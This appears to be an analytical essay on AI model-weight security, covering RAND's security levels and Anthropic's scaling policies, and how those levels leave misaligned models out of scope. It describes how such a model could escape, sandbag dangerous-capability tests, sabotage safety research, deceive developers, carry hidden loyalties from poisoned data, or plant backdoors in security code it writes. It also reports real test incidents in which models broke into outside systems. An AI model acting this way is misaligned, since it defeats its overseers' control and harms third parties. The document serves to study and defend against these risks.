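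The reply is that companies could agree on a narrower rule, such as not training a model expected to automate AI research until its weights are protected at SL4. Several companies would have to accept the rule, and someone would have to check that they followed it. Without an accepted test for SL4, a company under commercial pressure could claim to have reached it too early, and a rival could dispute even a true claim.

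### Planning for theft

A more pessimistic view is that the strongest states will break in no matter what companies do. Some of RAND's experts already thought so in 2024. A state can keep trying for years and needs to succeed only once. On this view, it is reckless to base safety plans on the assumption that only responsible companies will ever hold the most capable models.

Planning for theft would shift effort towards limiting the harm it causes. Governments could strengthen defences against biological attacks and fix vulnerable software before criminals get the same tools. Anthropic took a similar step when, before any general release, it gave Mythos Preview to organisations that secure critical software. Governments could also seek agreements with rival states on how to use such models, because an agreement would still matter after a theft.

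The danger is that companies treat pessimism as a reason to spend less on security. Protection that fails in the end can still be valuable. It might delay a thief by a year, giving software makers time to fix many flaws, or force a state to use methods it would rather save for another target. It also keeps out criminals, who are more likely than a state to publish or sell what they steal. A thief who gets the weights still needs enough chips to run them on a large scale.

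Planning for theft is compatible with trying to prevent it. A sensible plan depends on how long the weights are likely to stay safe, and at SL3 nobody should assume they will stay safe from a determined state for very long.

### The case against tighter security

Better security for model weights could make the rivalry between the United States and China more dangerous. If Chinese leaders cannot copy American models or find out what those models can do, they may assume the worst and speed up their own programme, or try to sabotage the American one. If the US government moves AI development into guarded facilities, they may see the move as preparation for war.

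A good reply is that a company can secure its weights and still publish what its models can do, how it tests them and what has gone wrong. Theft creates fear too, since a country that expects to lose its lead within months has a strong reason to use that lead quickly. Anthropic's policy allows weaker security among members of a credible international safety regime, but no such regime exists with China. Compartments and secret projects also do tend to grow beyond the files they were meant to protect.

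Outside researchers would also lose access. Some tools for studying the inside of a model need its full weights, which SL3 allows very few people to handle freely. This could harm security itself, because outside researchers help find weaknesses. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has fixed. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also independently investigated the alignment problems behind OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

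Companies can meet much of this objection by letting outside researchers work on secure machines inside the company, as some employees already would at SL3. The researchers could run experiments without being able to take the weights. The company would still decide whom to admit and what they may publish, so this arrangement suits invited evaluators better than academics who want to pursue an idea the company dislikes.

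The most serious objection is that strict security concentrates power by leaving a small group in control of very capable systems that nobody else can inspect. The August report disclosed that Anthropic has a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it uses internally and does not plan to release. Faisal reports that in the same week as the Financial Times story, the National Security Agency warned that unpublished discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. There is an obvious reason for this kind of secrecy, since releasing the discoveries could expose private and military data, but it also gives a few companies and officials an advantage over everyone else.

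Leaving the weights easy to steal would be a poor remedy, since the people most likely to benefit are intelligence agencies and criminals. Some security measures also restrict those in charge. If several people must approve every copy, an executive can't quietly take the model for personal use. This works only while the approvers are free to refuse. If the same executive appoints them, or one government agency runs both the data centre and the inspections, the measures restrict everyone except those in charge.

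## The misalignment concerns the levels left aside (2023 to 2026)

The reviewers who place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 are judging how well each company keeps people away from its weights, not whether it can trust the model itself. RAND's scale does not cover Jan Leike's 2023 fear that a misaligned model might copy its own weights to a server outside its developer's control. It also does not cover the many ways such a model could do harm without copying itself elsewhere.

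### Every attacker is a person or an organisation

RAND measures its grades of attack in "individuals", from one at OC1 to 1,000 at OC5. Its examples are hobbyists, criminal groups, terrorists, disgruntled employees, companies that spy on rivals, and states. Nowhere in the study or its appendices does a model act on aims of its own. Four passages come near:

- At SL3, the company tells staff that it monitors their use of the weights, in order to deter "nonaligned employees". These are people, not models.
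- Several attack vectors involve a model that an outsider manipulates, for instance with a prompt that makes it run harmful code. The model is the attacker's tool.
- At SL4, test software inside the protected setup tries to copy itself and contact the internet. An escaping model might do the same, but RAND includes the test to check the isolation.
- At SL3 and SL4, a separate AI model may screen requests and answers for signs of an attack. Here a model is one of the guards.

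RAND's team probably knew about the worry. It thanked Paul Christiano for his insights, and Anthropic had consulted him in 2023 on tests of whether a model could copy itself and survive. RAND also invited experts to comment on the study's scope, as the interview questions in its appendix show, but it does not record whether anyone objected.

RAND's levels combine people, time and money in proportions that suit human attackers, so no single level matches a misaligned model. A company might try to treat the model as an OC3 insider, since it already has access to sensitive systems, but its labour could be close to that of OC4. If 1,000 copies worked around the clock at a person's pace, they would do about 84 years of full-time work in a week, compared with 100 years for an entire OC4 operation. Yet the copies would have only an OC1 budget, or perhaps no money at all, and no spies or legal cover.

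RAND's scores also reflect whether an attacker would be willing to carry out an attack. Experts can estimate a crime syndicate's willingness from past crimes. But a model's willingness is itself in dispute, and in 2024 there was little experience from which to judge it.

### From "containment" to "security" at Anthropic

Anthropic had begun with a broader idea in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, which separated the risks of people using a model from "containment risks", which come from merely possessing one. Its two examples were someone stealing a model and using it to make weapons of mass destruction, and the company building a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use". Anthropic would use its containment measures to decide when it could safely train a model or continue training it.

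Early signs of independence were enough to require ASL-3. A model met this threshold if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to gathering resources and surviving in the real world, assuming nobody tried to stop it.

The ASL-3 measures did much less to prevent escape than this definition suggests. Anthropic's summary listed three for containment: hardening security against thieves, testing for signs that a model was approaching ASL-4, and restricting internal knowledge of training methods. The tests might have revealed that a model was becoming able to escape, and the rule that staff could access the weights only indirectly would have made escape harder. But Anthropic designed the security measures for human attackers and listed none specifically for confining a model that was trying to escape.

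A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the company's containment measures with Security Standards, which protect models from "unauthorized access, theft, or compromise by malicious actors". The ability to replicate no longer triggered ASL-3, and Anthropic mentioned it only as an example of a capability that might deserve similar attention.

Anthropic no longer treated misalignment as part of security, but it still planned to address it. It cited the risk of an AI system subverting its operators' goals as an example of the future risks for which it would refine the policy. It also expected to need a strong written case about misaligned goals once a model could automate AI research.

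Under the 2023 definition, the security team had to show that it could contain the model as well as stop thieves. From October 2024, it could meet its standard by stopping thieves alone. None of the 17 controls that Anthropic planned for ASL-3 that month was aimed at a model's own behaviour. When Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025, its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described ASL-3's purpose as preventing misuse, partly by "protecting model weights from being illicitly obtained".

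Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. In February 2026, it therefore published a misalignment report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It had already promised such reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

It makes sense to handle the two problems separately, because testing a model's honesty takes different skills from securing a data centre. But someone still has to decide what a model may access inside the company, and neither team might take on that task.

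### Which of RAND's measures would restrain a model

Many of RAND's measures against theft would also make it harder for a model to escape, because the model would have to get the same large file out through the same channels as a thief. The table sorts some of these measures by how much they would help.

| Measure | First level | Effect on a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on output | SL3 | Slow down a model that is sending out its weights, but let short messages through |
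| Physically separate setup for the weights | SL4 | Leaves few connections through which the weights could travel |
| Two people approve changes to sensitive code | SL3 | Stops a model from changing the code alone |
| 24-hour wait before changes to code that handles the weights | SL4 | Gives people time to read what a fast-working model proposes |
| Alerts for large amounts of unreadable output | SL3 | May expose a model that hides data in its answers |
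| Logs that the hardware makes impossible to edit | SL4 | Preserve evidence of what the model did |
| Fake weights as bait | SL3 | May expose a model looking for weights to copy, though many experts think such bait is ineffective |
| Background checks and screening | SL3 | Remove a few people who might deliberately help a model |
| Guards and locked buildings | SL1 | Almost none, since the model is already inside |
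| Vetting of investors | SL4 | Almost none |

The limits on output carry over best to misaligned models, because they slow the transfer of the weights equally whether a hacker or the model starts it. But a model might need to send only a few sentences to ask an outsider for help.

The SL3 limit is also workable partly because people read slowly. Models read much faster, so if they do the research, the company must either loosen the limit or keep the models on the protected side of it, as the SL5 draft does.

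Screening staff is a limited defence against manipulation. RAND points out that a spy can pose as anyone and adapt the story to an employee's beliefs. If the employee thinks AI is advancing too fast, the spy can claim that the theft will slow it down. A persuasive model could do the same, and a background check would not reveal which loyal employees might believe it. Training staff to recognise manipulation would be more useful.

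RAND's other defences against insiders also depend on the insider being human. RAND wants staff to learn what behaviour to report, because a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking material found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases. It also suggests warning staff that the company will prosecute anyone who tampers with sensitive files. A model can't be prosecuted, and it doesn't show the warning signs that colleagues might notice in a person, such as money troubles or late hours. A model that can detect when it is being monitored might also behave well only at those times.

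### Harms that none of the measures addresses

A misaligned model could do a great deal of harm even if its weights stay secure. The simplest case is deception in normal use. RAND's approved interfaces take in text and return answers, which counts as safe because a single answer reveals almost nothing about the weights. But these interfaces also let false answers through, so limits on output will not stop a model from misleading its developers about the result of an experiment or deliberately performing badly when they test it for dangerous abilities.

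A model that helps with safety research could similarly sabotage it by doing the work slightly badly, so that a method for detecting deception appears to work when it doesn't. The company might then rely on that method for its next model.

A model might also have a hidden loyalty, a tendency to serve someone other than its developer, such as a foreign state or one of the company's executives. Someone could create it by altering the training data. RAND explicitly left out poisoned training data because it is less likely to be a step in stealing weights. RAND's controls on "sensitive interactions" cover access to the weights, code that can reach them, and code or settings that affect security, but not the choice of training data. Comparing the finished weights with a trusted copy would not reveal the loyalty either, because the trusted copy would have it too.

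Thiergart and colleagues do cover tampering in the SL5 draft, and would screen all data from outside. This screening would not stop an employee who was allowed to prepare the training data from tampering with it. It also would not help if a model became misaligned by accident, from data that nobody had tampered with.

Finally, a model can act on the outside world without leaving the company. RAND's benchmarks mainly protect the machines that hold the weights, along with the people and equipment around those machines. An AI agent acts through other machines by running programs, sending messages and using accounts. A company could meet every SL4 requirement for its weights and still give the model an account with permission to delete customer records.

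### A model that writes the security code

These problems can also undermine protection against thieves. A company at SL3 might have good reasons to ask its best model to write the code that controls access to the weights. Greg Brockman of OpenAI expects AI to help write much safer code, and RAND wants companies at SL3 to enforce security rules through code wherever feasible, instead of relying on staff to follow instructions. But the model might be misaligned, and its aims might include getting its weights out.

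A model could write a useful function for researchers and leave a weakness in it that need not look suspicious. RAND's example is a function that runs the model, scores the result by any formula the researcher chooses, and returns the score. RAND warns that an engineer could easily use this function to extract the weights, even though it sounds like ordinary research.

Two people must approve the change, so the safeguard depends heavily on how carefully they read it. If the model proposes 200 changes a day and a careful reviewer can check 20, the company needs 20 full-time reviewers, because two people must read each change. That is most of the security team that RAND requires of a small company at SL3. The reviewers will be under pressure to hurry, or to let another copy of the model check the changes.

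Using another copy of the same model as the second reviewer would remove most of the benefit of a second approval. If each of two human reviewers has an independent 2 per cent chance of being corrupt, both will be corrupt in one case in 2,500. Two copies of a model are likely to share whatever is wrong with it, so if there is a 2 per cent chance that the model is misaligned, both could fail together in one case in 50.

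After approval, the flawed code would be part of the trusted copy of the security software. Some of the company's other checks would then protect the flaw, because comparing the running version with that copy would only confirm that the flaw was still in place.

Adding layers of defence would not help much if the same model wrote them all. A model that had put a weakness in each layer could get through even the eight layers of SL5. The SL5 rule on software suppliers would not prevent this, since it allows software that the company builds itself.

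RAND's experts rated deliberate backdoors in access systems as infeasible for anyone below OC4. Planting one in widely used technology normally takes great influence over a standard or a supplier. A model that writes the code for its company's access systems already has such influence within the company. Deliberate flaws can also last a long time. RAND cites one in the export version of TETRA, an encryption standard for police radios. The flaw had existed since 1995 but became public only in 2023.

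Some defences would still work. A cable with limited capacity restricts the flow of data whatever the software does. RAND's SL3 also calls for an elite outside team that can read the code and attack the system, which might find the weakness whether it was deliberate or a mistake. The company could also have people write the most critical parts, which is more practical if it follows RAND's advice to keep the code that touches the weights as small and simple as possible.

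The case is hypothetical, but a foreign hacker who found the weakness could exploit it just as the model could. When a company lets a model write its defences, its protection against thieves depends partly on whether the model is trustworthy, so the company can't treat theft and misalignment as fully separate problems.

### Whether RAND was right to leave misalignment out

RAND did not discuss misalignment when it explained its scope. There are three arguments for leaving it out.

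Theft was a concrete danger. In 2024, it would have been hard to show that a model escaping by itself met RAND's standard of evidence for attack vectors, since even Leike had thought the best models of 2023 were bad at the tasks escape would require.

Officials could also act against theft, because governments already had agencies, laws and security standards for dealing with spies and hackers. They had no comparable way to establish whether a model would try to escape. An official who doubted that AI could have dangerous aims could still agree that China should not get the weights. The study might have persuaded fewer officials if its case had also depended on a disputed theory about AI.

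The last argument is that measures against misaligned models "substantially overlap with nation-state defenses", as Thiergart and colleagues write. This is convincing for escape, because a network that keeps out 1,000 expert hackers should also be hard to leave, provided the company hasn't let the model write the defences. It is much less convincing for deception and sabotage, which don't require the model to get past any barrier.

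The main argument against leaving misalignment out is that people may mistake a high security level for control of the model. A company might spend years and a large part of its budget reaching SL4, and its board, customers and regulators might take this as evidence that its AI is safe, even though the model could be just as deceptive as before. The risk might even grow if the company gave the model more important work because it was well guarded.

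Strict secrecy can also make a model harder to examine. At SL5, researchers who study models' internals would have to do some of their work on a copy in an isolated network, and that copy might differ from a later version that had received more training.

Officials who learn about AI risk mainly through RAND's security levels may also come to think only of foreign thieves. The December 2026 reports, which were about Chinese and other state hackers, fit this pattern. But the EU's Code of Practice and NIST's draft both extend the idea of an insider to AI.

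The omission was therefore easier to defend in 2024 than it is now. It made sense to begin with attackers that people understood when models did little without supervision. As companies let models write code, run experiments and check one another's work, the harms that keeping weights secret can't prevent make up more of the danger.

### Misaligned models in later work

The SL5 draft of March 2026 goes further than RAND did. Thiergart and colleagues describe models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as "a distinct form of insider threat", whether the models are misaligned or someone has compromised them. Under the draft, a company would also choose its building rules based on whether it was guarding only against theft or also against sabotage and "autonomy threats".

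But this version has no measures specifically against misaligned AI. The gap matters because the draft's main scenario is a company close to fully automating its AI research. The insider with the most influence over that research could well be a model, but the draft's five grades of vetting are for people.

RAND has published separately on loss of control (when people can no longer direct or stop an AI system), including on how governments could prepare for such an emergency. It has not added loss of control to its security levels, and it still graded only human attackers in its July 2026 study of research secrets.

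In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic reported four such incidents, which happened because a mistake had left its models connected to the internet.

In these cases, Anthropic found misaligned behaviour. The models tended to misread evidence that they were dealing with real systems, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond their assigned tasks or had tried to evade oversight, and none of the cases was self-exfiltration.

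The incidents partly support the argument that defences overlap, since Anthropic believes they would not have happened if it had isolated the tests as intended. But RAND's benchmarks would not necessarily have ensured that isolation. The SL4 test for unwanted internet connections applies to the setup that holds the weights, while the connections in these incidents were in the environments where the models carried out their tasks.

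Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitoring systems would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its live systems for blocking dangerous actions caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated. A company that uses AI as a guard, as RAND suggests at SL3 and SL4, may have the same problem.

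Anthropic concluded that secure infrastructure would always be "only one of several necessary layers of defense", and that a model should behave well when the other layers fail. In one test based on the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic was unsure how well its tests predict real-world behaviour. RAND's scale doesn't measure differences in how models behave, so all three would earn the same security level if their weights had the same defences.
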